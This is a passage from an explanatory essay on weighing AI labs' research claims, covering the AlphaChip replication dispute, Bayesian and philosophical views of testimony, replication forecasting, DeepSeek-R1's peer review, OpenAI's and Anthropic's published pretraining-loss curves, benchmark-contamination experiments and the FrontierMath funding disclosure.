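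In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not run the method as *Nature* described it, because the team had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chip designs, and had used much less computing power. They also pointed out that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished Google evaluation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the company used the method in three generations of its chips. *Nature* investigated, and in September 2024 published an addendum with more details of the method. Google said the investigation "found entirely in our favor", as quoted in Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

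The San Diego team repeated its tests in 2025 with pre-training, more computing power and Google's own code. The table gives the wire length of each finished layout, where shorter is better. The units differ between rows, so numbers can only be compared within the same row.

| Public design | AlphaChip, as rebuilt | Simulated annealing | Academic tool | Commercial tool | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
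| Ariane | 465 | 398 | 513 | 405 | 468 |
| BlackParrot | 332 | 289 | 269 | 231 | 259 |
| MemPool | 112 | 115 | 113 | 103 | 108 |

Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. AlphaChip produced wires 9% to 44% longer than the commercial tool's and narrowly beat the human on one of the three designs.

These results count heavily against the claim that the method generally beats older tools. They are weaker evidence about the original result, because nobody outside Google can get the five blocks or the 20 others that Google used for pre-training. The method might work well on Google's chips after pre-training on similar ones and poorly elsewhere. Google's use of the method shows that its engineers found the layouts good enough to build, but it doesn't show that another tool would have done worse.

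As of 2026, no peer-reviewed study has independently confirmed the *Nature* result, and Google has published no results on public designs. Trade secrecy explains why Google withholds its own designs, but the company could test the method on public ones without revealing any secrets. Markov made a similar point to the journalist Halper, contrasting AlphaChip with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which many academic groups had validated through an open competition. On the critics' side, the ACM has attached an expression of concern to the published version of Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, while it investigates the article's disclosures.

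A report alone can't resolve a large disagreement about whether a finding is true. If one reader initially thinks the finding is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 5% likely, a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 leaves them 65 percentage points apart. A passed audit would narrow the gap to 17 points, and a failed one would bring both readers to zero.

### Hume, Ioannidis and Hardwig on trust

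In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. For less extreme claims, this means comparing the numbers of false and true reports in the first table. Among surprising claims, there are 9.5 false reports and 4.5 true ones, so a reader who followed Hume would not believe the lab. After an audit, the true reports outnumber the false ones by almost five to one, and the reader should believe the lab. Hume also noticed that people are too ready to believe reports of marvels because they enjoy surprise and wonder.

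Richard Price, who published Bayes's work after Bayes died, replied to Hume in 1767 that people often rightly believe reports of very improbable things. One of his examples was a lottery. Suppose a newspaper that is right nine times out of ten reports that ticket 427 won, out of 1,000 tickets. The prior probability was one in a thousand, but the reader should still be 90% sure that 427 won. If another ticket had won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake and also print 427 rather than one of the other 998 wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.1/999), or about 9,000.

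Price's argument explains why readers needn't doubt a score of 72.4% merely because that exact number was unlikely. It gives less support to a claim that a model is the best in the world. A misprint in a lottery result can produce any ticket number, but a lab's errors are more likely to survive when they favour its model, because engineers look harder for a bug when a score disappoints them.

Ioannidis applied similar reasoning to whole fields in his 2005 essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let *R* be the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests. A study detects a real effect with probability 1 − β and finds one that isn't there with probability α. The odds that a positive finding is true are then *R*(1 − β)/α. With the conventional values of 80% for 1 − β and 5% for α, the likelihood ratio (1 − β)/α is 16.

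He then added bias, *u*, the share of studies that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for example by trying several analyses and publishing the best. The likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − β + *u*β)/(α + *u*(1 − α))

If 20% of results that should have been negative are reported as positive (*u* = 20%), the likelihood ratio of a positive finding falls from 16 to 3.5. In a field where one hypothesis in 20 is true, the share of positive findings that are true drops from 46% to 16%. When *u* reaches 100%, the ratio is 1 and a positive report provides no evidence, because the researchers would have announced success whatever the data showed. An AI lab that keeps trying variants until one leads has a high *u*, which outsiders can't see.

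Ioannidis's claim that most published research findings are false follows from values he assumed for *R*, the pre-study odds that a tested relationship is true, and *u*, the amount of bias. In *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer (2019) report success rates of 39% to 62% for later projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, but those rates are low enough to make his concern reasonable.

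In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment or judged every part of it, so each had to rely on the others. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, provided one has good reason to think that someone else has it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that this depends on the other person's character. A trustworthy researcher has to be honest, competent and aware of the limits of their competence.

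Hardwig is right that nobody can check everything, and even a passed audit only moves the trust to the auditor. But his account doesn't tell a reader how far to trust a particular lab. Hume's does, because it bases confidence in a witness on experience of how often such witnesses turn out to be right. Few readers have that experience with an AI lab, so the likelihood ratio of 9 is mostly a guess. Auditing a random sample of a lab's ordinary claims would replace the guess with a measurement, even though most of the audits would find nothing wrong.

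### Where plausibility misleads

Reasoning from priors favours whatever people already believe. Hume himself gave an example of this problem, an Indian prince who refused to believe that water turns solid in cold countries. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly from his experience, but the prince was wrong. In the table, a reader who dismisses every claim whose probability stays below 50% rejects 4.5 true discoveries to avoid 9.5 false ones. In AI, where experience from two years ago is a poor guide to what models can do, such a reader would often be wrong.

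People also tend to count their priors twice, first in judging the claim and again in judging the evidence for it. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same method but different results. Reviewers rated the method as worse when the results contradicted their own views. A reader who thinks a claim is 5% likely, and then cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3 because the result looks odd, ends up thinking the claim is 14% likely instead of 32%.

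The better response to a surprising claim is to ask for the records. When a claim is easy to check, how plausible it seemed beforehand hardly matters. For example, readers can accept a computer-checked proof even if they thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one.

A researcher's reputation can legitimately count toward a finding's plausibility if it reflects how often their past claims held up, but people often give it more weight than that. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the colleague's name.

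Endorsements can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Someone who gave Toner-Rodgers's finding a prior of 5% might have moved to 32% on reading the preprint. Treating Acemoglu's praise as a second report with a likelihood ratio of 9 would have taken them to 81%. But if Acemoglu relied on the same unverified data, his praise added much less. A company's standing can suppress contrary evidence. During the chip-placement dispute, Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that some experts did not want to speak openly because of Google's influence over research resources.

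Plausibility is also limited because it usually concerns whether an effect exists, while readers often need to know how large it is. The American programme SCORE repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to 1%. Some of that drop was to be expected because the programme repeated only positive results, which over-represent studies whose effects were inflated by chance.

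It is quite plausible that an AI tool helps scientists find materials, but that gives little reason to believe the gain is 44% rather than 10%. A company deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the size of the gain. The same problem applies to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, because what matters is how fast the loss fell.

### How well experts judge plausibility

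Several groups have asked researchers to predict which findings will replicate, to test whether they can tell sound findings from unsound ones. Some use surveys, and others use prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds. The price of a contract can then serve as an estimate of the probability of success.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts from four projects on whether 103 findings would replicate. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for surveys. Markets overestimated the share of findings that would replicate by 14 percentage points, and surveys by 12.

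*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between market prices and replication outcomes for well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making. The correlation was 0.43, but with only 28 studies the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 0.69. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The paper concluded that forecasts can complement replications but not replace them.

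SCORE collected forecasts on about 3,000 papers and could test them against 37 replications. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that a prediction market classified a median of 73% of the findings correctly across several ways of scoring the forecasts, and groups that discussed each paper managed 68%, a difference of about two findings out of 37. The Center for Open Science's 2026 press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, instead gives 76% and 78%, which it labels as the results on each method's best-performing measure. A reader who saw only those two numbers would think the forecasters were better than they usually were.

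Accuracy also has to be compared with the result of always making the same prediction. A critic of psychology's methods points out on the blog Replication Index that only about 25% of social psychology findings replicated in one large project, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time. In SCORE as a whole, 49% of the papers replicated, so 73% accuracy is a real improvement over always predicting failure, which would be right only about half the time.

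Those results suggest how extreme a prior can be when it rests on expert opinion. If half of all findings replicate, and experts are right 73% of the time both about those that do and about those that don't, a favourable forecast supports a probability of 73% and an unfavourable one 27%. A very confident expert may know more than the average forecaster, but the priors in the example, 80% and especially 5%, are further from 50% than typical forecasts could support. Readers who are nearly certain about a claim before seeing any records should have a better reason than its plausibility.

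SCORE also tested automated systems, and they did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems could partly match the spread of human judgments but could not tell findings that replicated from those that didn't. The systems included markets of trading bots and models built on features of the papers, so their failure is weak evidence about today's language models.

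All of these forecasts concern the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* (2020) argued for adapting their lessons to AI research. Experts might forecast better there, because many claims resemble ones that others have tested recently, or worse, because the field changes quickly.

### What the referees of DeepSeek-R1 could check

Journal referees also judge plausibility, but they can ask for more evidence before a paper appears. The public usually doesn't see their reports, but *Nature* published those on DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

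*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports that a model could develop long chains of reasoning when its only reward was for correct, properly formatted answers. During training, an early version's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The referees asked for less human-like descriptions of the model and more information about its training data and safety, according to Scientific American. *Nature*'s editors wrote in an accompanying editorial that the referees also asked about contamination, and that DeepSeek responded with details of its precautions and results on tests published after the model's release. The accepted paper has a long supplement that includes a safety report.

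DeepSeek had already released the model's weights, so outsiders could test its performance. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that the company "basically showed its hand", though he thought it too early to draw conclusions about how the model works internally.

The referees accepted much less about the training data. The paper offers samples of the data and statistics about the rest. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that DeepSeek removed any text sharing a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its answer, which excluded about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrased questions, so scores on tests released before 2024 may be affected by contamination. *Why Did I Criticize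 That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, argues that the disclosures are insufficient because they detail the amounts of data but not its sources.

One of the paper's main comparisons also uses scores that DeepSeek could not check. DeepSeek had difficulty using OpenAI's o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's official reports. On AIME 2024, the paper lists 79.8% for R1, which DeepSeek measured itself, and 79.2% for o1. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is less than a fifth of one problem.

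The hardest question was whether R1 had learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from those models. In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but maintains that it did not include them on purpose. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested it would work without copied examples. Those attempts make DeepSeek's denial more plausible, but someone would have to examine the training data to confirm it.

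## A worked case: the pretraining-loss figures of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because outsiders do not have the sample. Within two weeks METR had analysed the figures, other commentators had offered competing explanations, and Anthropic had published a similar curve for its own models.

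AI companies rarely release pretraining-loss figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the ones used here in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Outsiders could not have done any of the analysis below without these figures.

### What log-perplexity measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The result is a base model, which the developer then trains further to reason and follow instructions. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, measures how badly the base model predicts a text.

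Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the sample, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_N*,

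log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)/*N*

If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity over the two would be (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.50. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of powerful internal models"). If these are averages per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. (These are geometric means, calculated by raising *e* to the power of minus the loss.)

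### METR's estimate

Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown instead.

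METR put the multiple at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). The steep line covers only about nine months, so the actual fall along it was about 0.12, from roughly 0.88 to 0.76.

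Loss fell unevenly over the period covered by the earlier line. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, then by less than 0.01 in the two years to o3, which had a loss of 0.902. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little different. The seven-fold figure therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's loss was mostly flat. The recent fall looks much less extraordinary when compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

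METR left the unreleased model out of its fit. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper, since OpenAI also dated that model to November. But a company can measure a model months before it would have launched it, so mixing unreleased models with released ones can make the end of a curve look too steep.

Cotra and colleagues also discussed what other data would help interpret the fall. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against the computation used to train each model, which would show whether OpenAI had learned to train more efficiently or had mainly used more computation.

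### Progress that arrived all at once

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI got better at pretraining in 2026 and may continue at the new pace. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), proposed a less dramatic version, in which OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power it had previously been unable to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years.

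Gw called this the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming it was definitely true, and criticised METR for leaving it out. The timing fits, because Spud appeared close to the break in METR's lines. The evidence for the backlog is still thin, consisting largely of a remark by an OpenAI executive and outsiders' beliefs about the company's earlier difficulties.

The models improved under both accounts, but the forecasts differ. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. OpenAI could help settle which account is right by publishing the training computation for each model and the dates when its researchers first found each major improvement in small experiments. If most of those dates fall in 2024 and 2025, the research advanced more steadily than the losses fell. Without these records, outsiders will have to wait for the losses of the next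 few models.

### A small or contaminated sample

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reported Ord's suspicion, doubted it but thought it possible. He noted that OpenAI had admitted that the held-out dataset was small.

Chance could produce this fall only if the sample were extremely small. Every model was tested on the same text, so the noise depends on how much the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token. If that difference had a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.01, and the fall of 0.12 would be 12 standard errors. It would be as small as two standard errors only if the sample had fewer than 300 independent tokens.

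But tokens from the same file are not independent, and a sample drawn from a few dozen files may not represent code in general. Newer models might be much better at one programming style that is common in those files. OpenAI could test this without releasing the code by publishing the number of files and each model's average loss on each one. If the loss fell on nearly every file, an unlucky sample would be a poor explanation for the overall fall.

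Contamination would also lower the loss. The code is private, so it is less likely than a public benchmark to have entered the training data through the web, but OpenAI may train on its own code, and copies of a file can spread through a company's systems. Perfectly memorising about 14% of the sample, with no improvement on the rest, would explain the whole fall from 0.88 to 0.76. Partial memorisation would have to affect more of the sample to produce the same fall.

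To rule this out, someone would have to search each model's training data for the held-out files and close copies of them. They could also test the models on code written after all of them had finished training. It would also help to know who wrote the sample. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of it, later models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well.

OpenAI called the sample its "current main evaluation dataset", according to overfeed.news. This wording suggests that OpenAI has used others, so it could have chosen this one because it gave a striking curve, though nothing indicates that it did. Readers could check if they had the losses on any other datasets.

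### A change of tokenizer

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz raised the concern that OpenAI's graph might not correct for the switch from the cl100k tokenizer, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, used for GPT-4o.

Suppose a sample has 400,000 characters and the old tokenizer puts four characters in each token, making 100,000 tokens. At a loss of 0.90 per token, the total loss is 90,000. If each new token covers 10% more text, or 4.4 characters, the sample has only about 90,900 tokens. If the model predicts the text as a whole exactly as well as before, the total loss is still 90,000, so the loss per token rises by 10% to 0.99 with no change in the model's ability.

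If o200k had this effect on OpenAI's sample and OpenAI did not correct for it, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would be about 0.82 on GPT-4's scale. The loss, which appears flat between the two models, would have fallen by 0.09 in 14 months. Pretraining would have improved more steadily than it appears to in the graph, and the multiple of seven would be too high.

That switch came in 2024, so it cannot have produced the fall in 2026. Another change of tokenizer could have produced the fall only if the new tokens covered about 14% less text. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that models with identical capacity can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ. Checking this requires very little data. OpenAI could state how many tokens the sample contains under each tokenizer, or report the loss per character. If it has already corrected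 for the change of tokenizer, it only needs to explain how.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's pretraining losses in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. A month earlier, Anthropic had been more guarded. It let METR see confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the unredacted version contained loss figures, but said he had no inside information.

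Anthropic's values, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model, are far lower than OpenAI's. Each company uses its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") explains, and its own units, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), so the lower values do not show that Anthropic's models predict better. For example, a loss of 0.9 per token equals a loss of 0.3 per character if a token averages three characters. Outsiders can compare when each curve bends, but a fall of 0.01 on one curve is not equivalent to the same fall on the other.

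机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. The average yearly falls between pairs of models, calculated from the values it reports, are more mixed.

| Period | Models compared | Loss | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
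| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| August to November 2026 | First and last unreleased models | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Up to that release, the named models show no clear acceleration in 2026. The three unreleased models suggest one, but they cover only three months. According to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributed part of the contrast to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

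Anthropic's curve supports the general claim that pretraining is still improving, and a fault in OpenAI's sample could not have affected that curve. It offers much weaker support for a sudden break. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That figure is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs.

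### Why other measures show no break

If OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at prediction, one might expect their scores on other tests to rise faster too. Neither of two capability indices shows a break when OpenAI's loss does. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The other is METR's own index, MCI, which METR used in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

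Anthropic published figures that show part of the reason. It scored OpenAI's models on its internal version of ECI, and 机器之心 and oaoage compared the scores with OpenAI's losses.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose by 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year. The index rose more slowly between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by about 17 points a year, even though the loss fell by 0.141. Kaplan attributes the earlier gains to reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and therefore leaves the base model's loss unchanged. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

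On 5 December Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a fuller explanation in a METR research note, which Techkoll summarises. They think models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by working through a problem before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly the same. The balance between this skill and prediction has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both indexes let models write as much as is useful. Steady progress on the indexes could therefore come from longer reasoning in some years and from pretraining in others.

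METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Earlier evidence fits the hypothesis fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, a time when OpenAI's loss was flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this speed-up was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025.

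Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because anyone can measure their losses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other material. This supports the idea that a large share of progress doesn't show up in the loss, though Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

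The missing break is also what one would expect if Ord were right and the fall in loss were an artefact. METR's hypothesis explains why the missing break is weak evidence for Ord's view, but doesn't rule that view out. Giving old and new OpenAI models questions that they must answer without reasoning first could help distinguish the two explanations. If the base models really improved that much, scores should rise faster in 2026. Outsiders could try this on models that are still available and allow such a restriction.

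### How much to believe

Anyone can check METR's slopes by fitting lines to the published points, but readers have to take the losses themselves on trust. It is reasonable to believe that OpenAI obtained roughly these values on its sample, because publishing them gave competitors useful information and METR's staff, who know the field well, treated them as real data. Even if OpenAI reported the losses honestly, the sample could have been contaminated or the tokenizer inconsistent.

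A reader can be more confident that OpenAI's newer models are better than its older ones, because benchmark scores and published mathematical results support this independently. Those results don't confirm the loss figures, since the models that produced them had also gone through reinforcement learning. Some improvement in pretraining was already plausible, so by Bayes' rule modest evidence is enough to make it very likely. A seven-fold acceleration was much less expected, and neither Anthropic's curve nor the capability indexes clearly show one. The evidence best supports the reading that OpenAI's loss fell unusually quickly after a long flat stretch, though the size of the drop may not carry over to other text.

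Outsiders cannot test whether the sample stayed out of training, how large the fall would be on different text, or how much of the fall came from delayed work. Publishing the private code would not be enough, because calculating log-perplexity also requires the probabilities from each base model, and customers normally get only the later, further-trained versions. OpenAI could instead run its base models on a public benchmark built for this purpose, such as *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which covers 546 kinds of English text and code. Its text has been public for years, so contamination could explain a low loss on it. But if the same break did not appear there, that would be strong evidence that the break was peculiar to OpenAI's sample.

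## Reasons for withholding data and how far they reach

OpenAI has at least two good reasons not to publish the code on which it measured its models' losses. Later models could train on the code, which would spoil the test, and competitors could read it. Neither reason applies to the number of files in the sample or the average loss on each file, and those figures would settle several doubts about the result. Nearly all the usual arguments for secrecy likewise justify withholding only some of the records.

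### Published tests leak into training data

The argument for keeping test questions secret is that tests posted on the web tend to end up in training data, which can raise a model's score above what its ability warrants. Developers can't reliably filter the tests out, because copies circulate in reworded and translated forms.

Several experiments from 2026 tested the last premise by contaminating models on purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, but these made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally add. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded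 the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

Smaller doses of test data can still matter, because later training can bring back their effect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models of up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two tests near the start. Scores jumped, then fell almost to the level of matching models trained without the tests. The researchers then trained all the models further on clean examples of the same kinds of task, as developers often do before a release. The contaminated models scored higher again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by about 4 at most, an advantage that a developer who checked only the base model would have missed.

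For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, of which the right one could be identified only with a private fact. One copy of each model trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so every task had a score with exposure and a score without it. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike the gains on MATH, these survived rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points) and a change in the structure of the task (2.8 to 5.6 points), so rewording an old test is not a dependable way to repair it. The gains probably survived because Singh's models had learned a single fact that decided the answer in every version of a task, whereas the MATH models had to reproduce a whole solution.

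Commercial developers' models show signs of much heavier exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four published base models on 20 benchmarks by giving each model some solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Marking every reproduced item as wrong cut ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This correction penalizes the model for items it might have solved anyway, but it also misses any item the model had seen and did not reproduce.

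There are strong reasons to keep new test questions private. The main drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them the way OpenAI's engineers found mistakes in the public problems in SWE-bench Verified.

The risk of leakage justifies withholding unpublished questions, their answers, and transcripts that quote either. It doesn't justify withholding the grade for each question, such as the 500 grades behind a score of 72%, because a numbered list of ones and zeros contains nothing to memorise. (With multiple-choice questions, the lab should leave out the model's choices, since a choice marked correct gives away the answer.) It also doesn't justify withholding settings, the number of runs or the grading code. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used public harness that gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, which they could trace and fix because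 the code was open. Once a test is public or retired, leakage gives a lab little reason to withhold anything.

### Private tests and FrontierMath

When a test is private, readers have to trust that its makers wrote sound questions and that no company that has seen the questions trains on them. A company may see the questions even if it never receives the test, because anyone testing a model on the company's servers has to send them there.

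FrontierMath is a private set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts for Epoch AI, which announced it in November 2024. In December OpenAI reported a record score for its model o3. Around that time Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen most of the solutions.

Epoch AI gave those details later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI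 announced o3.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known any of this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Their secrecy was meant to protect the test from leaks, but a company that would be tested on it had a copy.

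Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. In its first reply, in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that a held-back set would allow independent checks. OpenAI's staff had also publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out".

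Neither reassurance could confirm o3's score at the time, because outsiders can't check a verbal agreement and Epoch AI had not finished the held-back set. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on that set. These disclosures don't indicate that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company with access to a test can benefit without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

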